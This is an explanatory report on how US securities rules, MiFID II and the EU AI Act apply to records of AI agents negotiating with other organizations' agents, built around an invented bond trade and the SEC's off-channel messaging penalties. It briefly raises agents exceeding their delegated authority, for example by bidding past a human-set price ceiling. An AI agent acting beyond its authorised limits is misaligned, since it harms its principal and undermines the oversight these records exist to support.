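# Recordkeeping and Audit Rules for AI Agents That Communicate Across Organizations

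## What records do two organizations' AI agents leave when they negotiate?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions for someone, without a person approving each step. Companies and public bodies use such agents mostly for internal work, but some have begun to let them deal with agents that belong to others to ask for a price, place an order or settle the terms of a contract. Employees who do these things leave letters, emails and recorded calls, and a good deal of law relies on these records. Securities regulators inspect brokers' messages, courts order companies to hand over correspondence, and citizens request files from public bodies. The drafters of those rules mostly had communication between people in mind, and few of the rules mention messages that one organization's software writes and another's reads. Existing rules therefore only partly settle what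 the two organizations should log, how long they should keep it, and who may read it.

### Agents, principals and logs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a large language model that receives instructions, with software around it that turns its text into actions and feeds back the results. The agent plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. Each turn of this loop can leave a plan, an action and a result, so agents produce much more material than a chatbot that answers a single question.

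An agent's principal is the organization or person it acts for. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a note from FINRA (the body that oversees broker-dealers in the United States), starts from the everyday meaning of "agent", someone with authority to act for a person or organization. Software doesn't fit that meaning well, since it owns nothing and nobody can sue or dismiss it. In practice, software acts for a principal when the principal has given it a task and some limits. Reid and colleagues add that a responsible party should be identifiable and answerable for what each agent does. The risks Ruppert lists include agents that exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and chains of reasoning too complicated to trace afterwards.

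A log is the set of entries a system writes automatically about what it sent, received and did. A required record is information that a law or rule obliges an organization to keep. The two only partly overlap. A system may log thousands of connection times that no rule requires, while a manager may give an approval that must be recorded over the phone, where no system logs it. Saurack (2026) points out in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* that US regulators have not said whether a prompt to an AI model, or the model's output, is a record under Rule 17a-4, which governs what broker-dealers must preserve. A broker-dealer can therefore have a very full log without knowing which entries it must keep.

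### How far firms use agents

AI agents are already common inside financial firms. The best evidence for the United Kingdom is the survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times*'s coverage, 80% of the responding firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. These percentages are rough because about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire and they were reporting on themselves.

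Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. The agents they heard about that dealt with outside parties had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents that customers submit or answering queries from a handbook. Even within a single firm, they found few agents that anyone had deliberately connected to one another.

Dealings between two organizations' agents mostly appear in the news as trials and firsts. *HSBC, Ant Digital Test AI-Agent Micropayments* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes agents paying less than $2 at a time for services on a test network. *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* (Осипов, 2026) reports that Russia's first cross-border deal between two AI agents, one Russian and one Indian, was announced at a conference in November. Figures for consumers' agents give a sense of the volumes. *AI companies want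 agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from Uber's earnings call that agents booked four rides and 500 food deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries in all.

### A bond trade with two prices

The following trade is invented and somewhat ahead of current practice. According to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

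An investment adviser, a firm that manages money for clients, wants to buy a corporate bond with a face value of $5 million. Traders quote bond prices per 100 of face value, so a price of 98.50 means a payment of $4,925,000. A human at the adviser approves 98.50 as the most that the firm's agent may pay. The agent then contacts its counterparty, the agent of a broker-dealer that has the bond to sell. Six agent-to-agent messages pass between them:

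1. The adviser's agent asks for a price on $5 million face value.
2. The dealer's agent offers the bond at 98.80.
3. The adviser's agent bids 98.20.
4. The dealer's agent comes down to 98.60.
5. The adviser's agent goes up to 98.40.
6. The dealer's agent accepts.

Afterwards the adviser's log shows a purchase at 98.40 and the dealer's log shows a sale at 98.60. On $5 million the difference is $10,000.

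Each log shows the last price its own side named, so perhaps the sixth message was loosely worded, something like "agreed at the last level". But a message may also have arrived twice or out of order, the software on one side may have logged the wrong figure, or someone may have edited a log later. No one can tell from the two price entries alone which explanation is right. The adviser also needs to know whether its agent kept to its limit. At 98.40 the agent stayed $5,000 inside the limit, but at 98.60 it went $5,000 over, and the adviser would have lost control of its agent in addition to having a dispute with its dealer.

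### Who holds what

The trade produces a good deal more than two price entries. Six kinds of material could bear on the dispute.

| Material | In the bond trade | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages exchanged | The six messages | Both sides, each in its own copy |
| Private instructions | The adviser's ceiling of 98.50; the lowest price the dealer will take | Each side holds its own |
| Reasoning traces | Text the adviser's model produced while comparing 98.60 with the ceiling | Each side holds its own, if the model's supplier passes it on |
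| Tool calls | A look-up of recent prices; a check of the dealer's inventory | The side whose agent made the call, and often whoever runs the tool |
| Human approvals | The sign-off on 98.50 | The adviser |
| Model version and settings | Which model each agent ran on, and how its owner had configured it | Each side holds its own; an outside supplier may too |

When two organizations' AI agents negotiate, only the messages they exchange reach both sides. The agents can send these messages over Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol, and each agent can communicate with its tools over another, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

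There is a commercial reason to keep the instructions private. A dealer that knew the adviser's ceiling was 98.50 would have little reason to sell at 98.40. But anyone judging whether the adviser's agent obeyed would need to see the ceiling.

Approvals are easy to lose because they happen outside the system that executes the trade. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) write that traditional logs typically capture the execution of a payment without linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it, or how authority passed down to the software that acted. In the bond trade, such a log might show the purchase at 98.40 but not the 98.50 figure or who set it. They have submitted the document as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it is so far only a proposal. They want the user, the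 agent and any outside service each to record their own behavior. The service's entry is useful because it describes the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. If the adviser's agent looked up recent prices with a data vendor, the vendor's log could be used to check the adviser's.

The draft also provides for reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, but only "where exposed by the model". Organizations cannot log traces that their suppliers don't provide, which probably affects many firms, since 凤凰网 reports that 53% of the AI systems that firms in the UK survey considered most important came from third parties.

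An investigator needs to know the model version and settings to set up a fair test of how the agent behaves. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt and do not perform consistently across repeated trials. Even with the same model and instructions, a second run might settle at a different price, so rerunning the negotiation is a poor substitute for having recorded it.

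### What the records are for

How much of this an organization needs depends on what it wants the record to do.

Supervision requires the least detail. The ceiling, the approval and the price are enough for a manager at the adviser to check whether the agent kept to its limit, preferably in time to stop it. Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible in a way that the humans responsible can interpret and act on, and they warn that the volume of actions and messages grows with the number of agents. Complete transcripts of every negotiation would be more than the manager could read. The bond trade also shows a weakness in supervising from one's own log. The adviser's log shows a price of 98.40, which is under the ceiling, so the trade passes and nobody at the adviser has a reason to look again until the dealer asks for another $10,000.

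To prove what the parties agreed, the adviser needs the exact words of the messages, when each side sent and received them, and some evidence that each agent had authority to deal. The reasoning traces help much less because the other side never saw them. Who kept the record matters most, since the adviser and the dealer each wrote their own log and each has $10,000 at stake in having its version accepted. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent that records itself can produce useful operating data but cannot on its own give an outsider proof that the other party cannot deny. Adding detail to the adviser's log would not turn it into such proof.

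Someone reconstructing an incident wants nearly every record. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveler ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be canceled. Without records that connect the request to each hand-off and to the final booking, the traveler cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong, or whom to ask for a refund. Reid and colleagues call this task attribution. They consider it a straightforward matter of record keeping when there is a single agent, but with several agents the fault can be hard to locate, and some outcomes have no single fault because they arise from how the agents interact. For the bond trade, an investigator would compare the sixth message as the dealer sent it with the same message as the adviser received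 it, then read what each model produced around that moment, which requires getting half of the material from the other firm.

Most private trades never have to be explained to the public. But if the adviser were investing for a public pension fund, the fund's members and taxpayers could reasonably ask what the fund paid, who authorized the purchase and under what policy. A page or two that a layperson can follow would answer them better than a transcript. The fund would also have to be careful about what it released, because publishing its agent's instructions would show every dealer the most it was willing to pay.

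## Do existing recordkeeping rules cover messages that no person wrote?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates both firms in the bond trade. Its rules required brokers and advisers to keep business correspondence long before anyone sent it electronically. If any existing rules cover agents' negotiations, these should. But they don't mention AI agents, so applying them means interpreting wording written for letters and memos.

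### What the dealer and the adviser must keep

The dealer falls under Rule 17a-4(b)(4) of the Securities Exchange Act. The current text is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, under *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. A broker-dealer must preserve "all communications received" and copies of "all communications sent", including internal memos and any approvals of these communications, if they relate to its "business as such". According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961 and the SEC has never defined it. The rule doesn't define "communications" either, except to say that the word includes sales scripts and certain recorded phone calls.

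In the bond trade, the dealer's agent received three messages and sent three. All six relate to the dealer's business because they concern the sale of a bond. The dealer must therefore keep all six if a message written by software for other software counts as a "communication".

The adviser's list is shorter. Rule 204-2(a)(7) of the Investment Advisers Act, printed in the eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, requires advisers to keep written communications about four subjects: recommendations and advice, movements of funds or securities, "the placing or execution of any order", and investment performance. The adviser's bids at 98.20 and 98.40 fit the third subject well, and so does the dealer's acceptance. The opening request for a price fits less well, because the adviser had not yet ordered anything. Suppose its agent had asked five dealers for a price and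 bought from one. The adviser could most easily argue that the rule doesn't cover the four exchanges that led to no trade, although a client would want to see them to judge whether 98.40 was a good price.

It is less clear whether the adviser's rule covers the sign-off on 98.50, which sets the limit on the agent's authority. The dealer's rule covers approvals and internal memos, but the adviser's rule mentions neither. A note between two of the adviser's employees may not count as a communication that the adviser "sent", so the rule might not cover it.

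Both firms have other duties that don't depend on the meaning of "communication". Broker-dealers must keep their written agreements. They must also keep a memorandum of each purchase or sale for their own account and copies of confirmations, as the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) notes. The adviser must write a memorandum of each order, showing its terms and "the person who placed such order". Software isn't a person in law, so the adviser would probably name the employee who approved the ceiling, even though that employee never decided to bid 98.40. Only the messages could settle the dispute, because the adviser's memorandum would show 98.40 and the dealer's would show 98.60.

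### Prompts typed to a chatbot

So far lawyers have argued mostly about a simpler situation, in which a broker-dealer's employee prompts a chatbot and gets an answer. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, use a hypothetical case to set out both sides. A compliance officer asks a personal ChatGPT account to draft the firm's procedure for reviewing its employees' own trades. The firm adopts the draft, which lacks some key elements. FINRA later asks who wrote it, but the officer has kept none of the conversation.

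The best argument against a duty to keep prompts is that, in the ordinary sense of the word, people communicate with other people but give commands to machines. On this view, a prompt is like a search query or a spreadsheet instruction, which people don't generally treat as correspondence. Diamond and Sheridan also suggest that a conversation about compliance paperwork may not concern the firm's "business as such", if that means trading securities. Their remaining argument against the duty is that the rule says "including" before "inter-office memoranda and communications" without adding "among other things", so those might be the only one-sided messages it covers. This seems weak, because "including" usually introduces examples, and drafters don't normally need to add "among other things" to make that clear.

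The arguments for a duty are also uneven. One is that prompts go to an AI company whose staff run the system and sometimes read what users type, so the officer was indirectly communicating with them. By that reasoning, a search query would be a communication with the search engine's employees. A firm could also avoid the duty by running a model on its own computers, which would be an odd basis for an exemption from recordkeeping. Another argument is that a chatbot session looks like a conversation and that the SEC treats messages the same way regardless of format. But a rule that covers messages in any format still covers only messages, and whether there was one is the point in dispute.

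Diamond and Sheridan's argument from the purpose of the rules is stronger. The officer's prompts would show an examiner how much care went into the procedure and where the mistakes came from, and a firm that deleted them could hide its shortcuts. But usefulness can't be the only test, because a phone call between two compliance officers might be just as revealing, and the rules were never meant to cover most phone calls. SIFMA, the trade association for brokers, banks and asset managers, makes that point about the rules' original design in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025).

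On wording alone, the case for treating an ordinary internal prompt as a required record looks fairly weak. Diamond and Sheridan still advise firms averse to compliance risk to restrict staff to approved tools that keep prompts and responses. They think the SEC's current leadership is unlikely to seek large penalties over AI records, but that future leadership might.

### Messages that leave the firm

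Unlike the officer's prompts, the dealer's offer at 98.60 went to another company, whose agent responded with a higher bid, so the comparison with a spreadsheet no longer works. If a salesperson had typed the same offer into a chat window, the dealer would certainly have had to keep it.

The wording of Rule 17a-4(b)(4) does not require a human author. The rule covers what "the member, broker or dealer" sends and receives, and those words refer to the regulated business, which is usually a company. In guidance from 2001, which Sidley quotes, the SEC said the duty to keep a message depends on its content and audience, not on whether the firm sent it on paper or by computer. An offer has the same content whether a person or software writes it, and its audience is the other firm even if software is the first or only reader.

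Other parts of Rule 17a-4 also suggest that it covers messages no person wrote. The SEC requires the audit trail for some electronic records to identify the individual who created a record only "if applicable", which suggests that it expected some records to have no individual author. It also requires firms that run internal trading systems to keep certain notices to customers even when they send them by "automated means". This last provision could be read to mean that the rule covers automated messages only where it mentions them, but that reading would have the strange result of letting a firm take any correspondence out of the rule by automating it.

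A more practical objection is the volume of messages. Two connected systems exchange many acknowledgments and status checks as well as offers, and a rule about "all communications" might seem to require keeping every one. The SEC's attention to content helps limit what must be kept, since a signal that a server is online hardly relates to the securities business. But some messages will be borderline. In the bond trade, an acknowledgment showing that the sixth message had arrived twice would look purely technical until the two firms compared their prices.

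FINRA's public statements support the view that AI authorship makes no difference, at least when investors see the result. In answers to common questions about its advertising rule, Rule 2210, FINRA says that firms are responsible for their communications, whether a person or an AI system wrote them, and must keep records of those that investors can reach through interactive platforms (quoted in Diamond and Sheridan). The obvious example is a chatbot on a broker's website, so the answers do little to settle whether firms must keep the compliance officer's prompts. They are more relevant to the bond trade, because Rule 2210 has a category for messages sent only to institutional investors, including investment advisers, and Rule 17a-4(b)(4) expressly includes communications subject to rules of this kind.

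The channel shouldn't matter much either. FINRA's *Books and Records* lists emails, instant messages, texts and chat messages as records firms must keep, including when their staff use a third party's channel. A protocol between agents would be another channel covered by this duty.

FINRA has offered only suggestions on AI agents specifically. Its 2026 oversight report, *GenAI*, repeats that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use AI. It then lists steps firms "may want to consider", such as storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version they used and when. It also suggests that firms consider how to track their agents' actions and decisions. Ignoring all of these suggestions would be unwise, but they do not themselves create a duty to keep a log.

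A broker-dealer probably must keep the messages its AI agent exchanges with a counterparty. In *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Choe and Patrone of the law firm Milbank include "AI-agent communications with customers and investors" in the growing range of possible records. But neither the SEC nor FINRA has ruled on the question, and Diamond and Sheridan doubt that either will say much more than that the rules are technology-neutral.

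The same reasoning does not extend to everything else the agent produces. Nobody receives a reasoning trace, so it resembles the officer's prompts more than the offer at 98.60. A look-up of recent prices leaves the firm when an outside vendor runs the tool, but it is similar to a search query. The dealer would therefore have to keep what its agent told the adviser, but perhaps not the text that would explain why the agent said it.

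### How a court read "business as such"

The phrase "business as such" has been challenged in court. In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, the SEC accused people connected with a broker-dealer of fraud over an oil and gas offering, and charged the firm itself with failing to keep text messages. Arete asked a federal court in Illinois to dismiss the recordkeeping charge, arguing that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague. It said that the SEC had given no meaningful guidance, that no court had ever interpreted the words, and that the agency had used settlements to stretch them to text messages. It also cited SEC commissioners who had criticized the agency's campaign.

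The judge refused in February 2026. Choe and Patrone recount that the opinion reproduces one of the text exchanges and finds that the messages covered fundamental broker-dealer matters, including customer solicitations and investments. The judge saw little else that "as such" could refer to. Because "the rules say what they say" for now, it did not help Arete that much of the industry had the same problem or that some commissioners wanted to modernize the rules.

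This makes it hard for a dealer to argue that an agent's offer to sell a bond falls outside the dealer's business. It probably also weakens the suggestion that compliance matters fall outside the business, since Diamond and Sheridan note that some of the texts Arete tried to exclude concerned compliance. But the ruling came from one trial judge, who was deciding only whether the charge could proceed. People had typed all the messages, so the court had no reason to ask whether software can be a party to a communication.

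The decision may also matter to whoever sets up an agent, because the court let the SEC proceed with a charge that individual representatives had helped the firm break the recordkeeping rule. It did so because they had texted despite knowing of a policy against it, from which the judge inferred that they knew nobody would retain the messages. An agent has no such knowledge in any sense the law recognizes, but an employee who connects it to a counterparty through a channel the firm doesn't capture might well have it. The SEC has collected more than $2 billion in penalties over business messages on such channels, which lawyers call off-channel communications.

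### SIFMA's proposal

Those penalties prompted the industry to ask for narrower rules. In its October 2025 letter to the SEC, SIFMA proposed limiting the recordkeeping duty to communications about the substance of investment or securities business, and protecting firms that have reasonable policies even if some messages go missing. It also proposed that some material should not count as a communication, including automatic meeting transcripts, text typed into shared documents, and "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools".

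The draft rules attached to the letter do not mention AI inputs and outputs. SIFMA explains in a footnote that the draft would exclude them anyway, because they are not communications between "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) or with the kinds of outside parties that the draft covers. Whether the draft covers a message therefore depends on who sends and receives it.

For broker-dealers, the draft would cover a written message in two situations. In one, the message passes between someone whom FINRA or a similar body requires to register with the firm, such as a trader or salesperson, and "one or more natural persons" who are customers, possible customers or other dealers. In the other, it goes to several registered people inside the firm. (The draft treats staff who handle certain swaps like registered people.)

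Now suppose that two dealers' agents negotiate the bond with each other. The draft requires a registered person on the side of the firm keeping the records, and neither agent is a person required to register, so on a plain reading their messages fit neither situation. The draft is unclear on whether the other dealer must be represented by a human, because "natural persons" may or may not modify "other members, brokers, or dealers". The answer doesn't change the result here.

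If the SEC adopted the draft as written, two dealers' agents could probably negotiate without either firm having to keep the messages as communications. A regulator could argue that the agent is only a tool and that the registered trader who gave it the task is the real sender. That argument works well enough when a trader writes an offer and has software deliver it, but it is much less convincing when the trader set a price limit in the morning and never saw the messages. SIFMA's stated wish to exclude all AI outputs also counts against it.

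The dealers would still have to keep records of the deal itself, because SIFMA's draft leaves in place the requirements for memoranda of purchases and sales and for confirmations, as well as the separate duty to keep written agreements. If the agents' last two messages formed the contract, they are arguably a written agreement, and the dealers would have to keep them for that reason. SIFMA also leaves the duty to supervise unchanged and expects some firms to keep more than the minimum. But the draft would not require records of the bargaining before the agreement or of negotiations that failed.

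The draft for advisers goes further, for reasons unrelated to AI. Its list of outside parties includes clients, investors, possible clients or investors, and other registered advisers, but not broker-dealers. Read literally, the draft wouldn't require the adviser in the bond trade to keep any of the six messages as communications, even if two people had typed them. The adviser would still have to keep messages among its own staff about placing the order, so an email approving the 98.50 ceiling would probably become a required record, but an approval that a manager entered directly into the agent's settings would not. The omission of broker-dealers may be an oversight, because the draft still refers to trade confirmations, which normally come from brokers.

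SIFMA's follow-up, *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), reports that the present rules lead firms to keep far too much at extraordinary cost, though it relies on what SIFMA calls small informal surveys of its industry. The complaint is reasonable, since storing an emoji does little to protect investors. But the examples in the letter are mostly office tools, such as meeting assistants and shared documents, and SIFMA probably wasn't thinking about software that makes offers to other firms. Excluding material that stays inside the firm would address most of the complaint while keeping those offers on record.

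### What the SEC has said it will change

The Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute, which represent advisers and funds, have also asked the SEC for new rules. In May 2026, they wrote in *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026) that unresolved questions of interpretation had made an update increasingly important. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, acknowledged in February that the agency hadn't clarified which electronic communications the adviser rule covers, according to MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026). Choe and Patrone report that Daly also thinks AI-generated records have made the confusion worse.

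On July 7, 2026, the SEC published an agenda that included its recordkeeping rules for advisers and broker-dealers. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) reports that the SEC planned to address the "appropriate scope" of advisers' recordkeeping and the burdens of electronic communications. For broker-dealers, the SEC planned to clarify the phrase "business as such". Sidley notes that the agenda marks both items as deregulatory, which suggests narrower duties. Proskauer (2026) lists October 2026 as the expected date for each.

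October has passed, and the SEC does not appear to have published either proposal by early December. It has acted on other parts of the agenda, proposing looser custody rules for advisers at the start of October (Shaw 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*) and cuts to what companies disclose about executive pay (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*). The delay isn't surprising, since K&L Gates had warned that agenda dates are aspirational and expected proposals to continue through 2027.

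There is therefore no proposed text on AI to examine. K&L Gates hopes the proposals will clarify what firms must keep when they use AI, but the agenda's descriptions, as the law firms report them, refer to electronic communications in general. The SEC has formally withdrawn a 2023 proposal that might have expanded recordkeeping in response to AI. For agents, the broker-dealer item may also define the wrong term. Buying and selling bonds is a dealer's business on any definition. The doubt is whether agents' messages count as "communications", and a new definition of "business as such" might not resolve it.

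### European rules on messages and on AI systems

The European Union has one law that requires financial firms to record communications and another that requires some AI systems to produce logs. MiFID II, its main law on investment services, is the closer match to the American rules. Article 16(7) requires investment firms to record phone calls and electronic communications that relate to trades on their own account or to handling clients' orders. It also covers communications that were meant to lead to such a trade but didn't, so a European dealer can't discard the record of a negotiation because it failed.

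Article 16(7) also has a clause written with people in mind. Firms must take reasonable steps to record communications on equipment that they have given an employee or contractor, or allowed one to use. An agent on a company server is neither. But the article's general duty isn't limited in this way, so a dealer that relied on the equipment clause to leave out its agent's messages would be taking a considerable risk. This too is an inference from the wording.

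The EU's AI Act bases its recordkeeping duties on the AI system and how people use it. Under Article 12, a "high-risk" system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The company that supplies the system (Article 19) and the organization that uses it (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

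Most commercial agents fall outside these articles because they aren't high-risk in the Act's sense. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is put to a use on a list of sensitive ones. The list includes screening job applicants and judging whether an individual can repay a loan, but not trading bonds or negotiating with suppliers. Even for a listed use, the required log is meant to help people detect risks and monitor the system, which doesn't necessarily require keeping the full text of each message to another company.

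As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so a company with a high-risk system would need to check which date now applies.

### Negotiations that none of these rules reach

The American securities rules and MiFID II apply to particular kinds of firm, and the AI Act's logging duties apply to particular kinds of system. Much business involves neither those firms nor those systems.

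| Negotiation between two agents | Rule that might require keeping the messages | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US dealer sells a bond to an adviser: dealer's copy | Rule 17a-4(b)(4) | Probably all six messages; no regulator or court has confirmed it |
| The same trade: adviser's copy | Rule 204-2(a)(7) | Probably the bids and the acceptance; the request for a price is less certain |
| EU investment firm sells a bond it owns | MiFID II, Article 16(7) | Probably all messages, even if no sale follows |
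| EU lender's agent assesses an individual's loan request, sent by that person's agent | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Events in the lender's system once the duties apply, not necessarily the messages |
| Manufacturer orders packaging from a supplier | None of these | – |
| Retailer agrees a delivery rate with a trucking company | None of these | – |
| Company renews its office software or books hotel rooms for staff | None of these | – |

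The negotiations in the last three rows are routine purchases that a company might hand to an agent early, partly because the stakes in each are small. Tax and accounting law will usually require both sides to keep the invoice and any contract. Those documents show the price each company believes it agreed to, but contain little about how the agents reached it.

Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders a year's supply of boxes, and the two companies' logs later differ by $10,000, as in the bond trade. If both companies had set their systems to delete agents' messages after a day, neither would have broken any of the rules above. They would have no messages to check the logs against, unless their contract required them to keep the messages or one of them had expected the dispute.

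## What did the penalties for off-channel messaging achieve?

From late 2021 to early 2025, the SEC penalized firms over off-channel communications, mostly business messages that employees of banks, brokers and advisers sent from their own phones. People rather than AI agents wrote all of these messages, but the campaign is still a useful guide to how regulators treat a firm that fails to keep some of the messages it is required to keep.

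### From JPMorgan to the last wave

The first large case came in December 2021. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), JPMorgan's securities arm admitted that its employees had often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. It had kept none of those messages, and it agreed to pay $125 million. On the same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2021), which regulates futures and swaps and has its own recordkeeping rules, ordered JPMorgan to pay another $75 million.

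The SEC announced that it was investigating other firms and invited them to report themselves. It then brought similar cases in groups announced together, known as sweeps. The largest came in September 2022. ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022) reports $1.1 billion in SEC fines for 15 broker-dealers and one affiliated adviser, and $710 million in CFTC penalties for 11 institutions. Banking Dive lists combined penalties from the two agencies of $200 million each for JPMorgan, Wells Fargo, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and $225 million for Bank of America.

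Later waves reached smaller firms and other kinds of business. In September 2023 the SEC charged ten firms, including Interactive Brokers and Robert W. Baird, which agreed to pay $35 million and $15 million respectively, according to JD Supra's *Pain in the App*. A year later, six credit rating agencies paid a total of $49 million, according to Nicodemus (2024). The last wave came in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, when nine advisers and three broker-dealers agreed to pay a total of $63 million. Choe and Patrone put the individual penalties in that wave between $600,000 and $12 million. Writing in March 2026, they noted that the SEC had brought no similar cases since.

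### Why the published totals differ

In the enforcement results it released in April, the SEC (2026) counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. That year began in October 2021, so the totals include the JPMorgan case.

The CFTC (2022) reported $796 million in penalties from 12 institutions for fiscal 2022, and a later CFTC statement put the total at $1.091 billion from 18. FX News Group's *CFTC imposes $30M fine on Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce* gives a total of $1.237 billion from 27 institutions by the time of that fine. The latest SEC and CFTC totals add up to about $3.5 billion, close to the "nearly $3.6 billion" in Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties*.

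Published totals differ mostly because they cover different agencies and dates. JPMorgan's penalty appears as $125 million in sources that count one agency and $200 million in those that count both. Sidley's *Latest Wave of SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* gives over $1.6 billion for the SEC alone as of September 2023. Case counts also vary because one order can name a firm and its affiliates. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) reports more than 80 SEC orders but more than 100 settling entities.

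### How a case worked

Investigators could work from samples of employees' personal devices. When the CFTC sampled devices at US Bank and Oppenheimer, it found that every employee in the sample had broken the firm's policy, according to Global Relay's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms*. US Bank paid $6 million and Oppenheimer paid $1 million. Such a sample can show that a practice is widespread, but not how many messages are missing across the firm. Morgan Lewis could not identify a formula behind the SEC's penalties, although they rose roughly with the size of the firm being penalized.

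In nearly all its cases, the SEC required the firm to admit what it had done, which it rarely does when it settles. Most firms also had to hire an independent compliance consultant for several years. Hiring the consultant was one of the standard undertakings, which are steps that a settlement requires but securities law otherwise doesn't.

An SEC order to carry out undertakings also immediately disqualifies a broker-dealer from FINRA membership, as the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). To stay in the industry, the firm must apply to FINRA and, if FINRA agrees, accept closer and more expensive supervision. In January 2025 the SEC stopped ordering firms to carry out the undertakings, so the brokers in the last wave avoided disqualification. Apex, which had settled five months earlier, asked for the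 same terms. The SEC refused by two votes to one, calling the request "settlor's remorse", and the court upheld the refusal in August 2026. Two brokers with much the same violation could therefore face very different consequences depending on the month in which they settled.

Firms that reported themselves could get better terms, but not predictably. The September 2023 wave included a group of related firms that had reported themselves, yet Nicodemus reports that no self-reporting firm avoided a fine altogether until two did in September 2024. Atom Investors, an adviser, discovered its missing messages while answering an SEC subpoena about someone else. It paid nothing, hired no consultant and made no admission. Qatalyst Partners settled the next day, also without a fine or a consultant, but had to admit the SEC's findings. Morgan Lewis found nothing in the Atom order to explain why the SEC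 had treated Atom more leniently than other firms that reported themselves.

### The Qatalyst order

The SEC's *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024) describes how Qatalyst, a San Francisco broker-dealer, had tried for years to prevent off-channel messages. The firm told staff as early as 2008 not to use unapproved apps for business, and in 2017 it gave them a way to text that kept copies. From 2020 it required everyone to have a work device. It trained staff at least once a year and had them attest in writing that they had complied. Between 2012 and 2023 it disciplined at least 17 people, some of them senior, for breaking the rules on electronic messages.

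Qatalyst's compliance staff read a random sample of messages from every approved system. But messages on personal phones never entered those systems, so sampling could not have revealed them. After the SEC's cases against other firms, Qatalyst examined a sample of its brokerage staff and found that several, including senior leaders, had discussed the business off-channel since at least 2021. The firm reported this to the SEC in March 2024.

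The SEC accepted that only "a small number" of people were involved, but still found that Qatalyst had willfully violated Rule 17a-4(b)(4). "Willfully" here means little more than that the firm knew what it was doing. The SEC also found that Qatalyst had failed to supervise its staff reasonably, because it did not monitor them enough to ensure that its policies "were always being followed". It censured the firm and ordered it not to break the rule again, but imposed no fine, citing the firm's self-policing, self-reporting, remedial steps and cooperation.

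SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected to the word "always". In a joint statement quoted in Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps*, they wrote that the SEC had equated "reasonableness with perfection" and that even well-intentioned firms could face enforcement "time and again". They also asked whether the rules should cover the modern equivalent of "oral chatter", and how a firm could check employees' own phones without invading their privacy.

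Although the commissioners were criticizing the supervision finding, the recordkeeping finding was even stricter. Qatalyst's procedures helped it avoid a fine but were no defense to the charge that messages were missing. This is close to strict liability, in which a firm is liable for a result no matter how careful it was.

### Whether the campaign was justified

The best evidence for the campaign comes from JPMorgan. While the bank's staff were texting, the SEC sent it subpoenas and requests in numerous investigations, and the bank often didn't search personal devices when it responded. It acknowledged that SEC staff had received evidence late and in some instances could never get it. The people breaking the policy included managing directors and other supervisors whose job was to enforce it. Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025) defends the campaign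 on this ground, arguing that the cases were about accountability more than technical violations. Atom's case also supports the SEC's argument, because the agency had requested the missing messages for an investigation of another party.

Critics said the penalties were out of proportion. Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines* reports that Uyeda called them "astonishing" given that the SEC had found no harm to investors. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Piper Sandler*, Mersinger (2024) of the CFTC feared that firms would take one case to mean that "everything is a business record".

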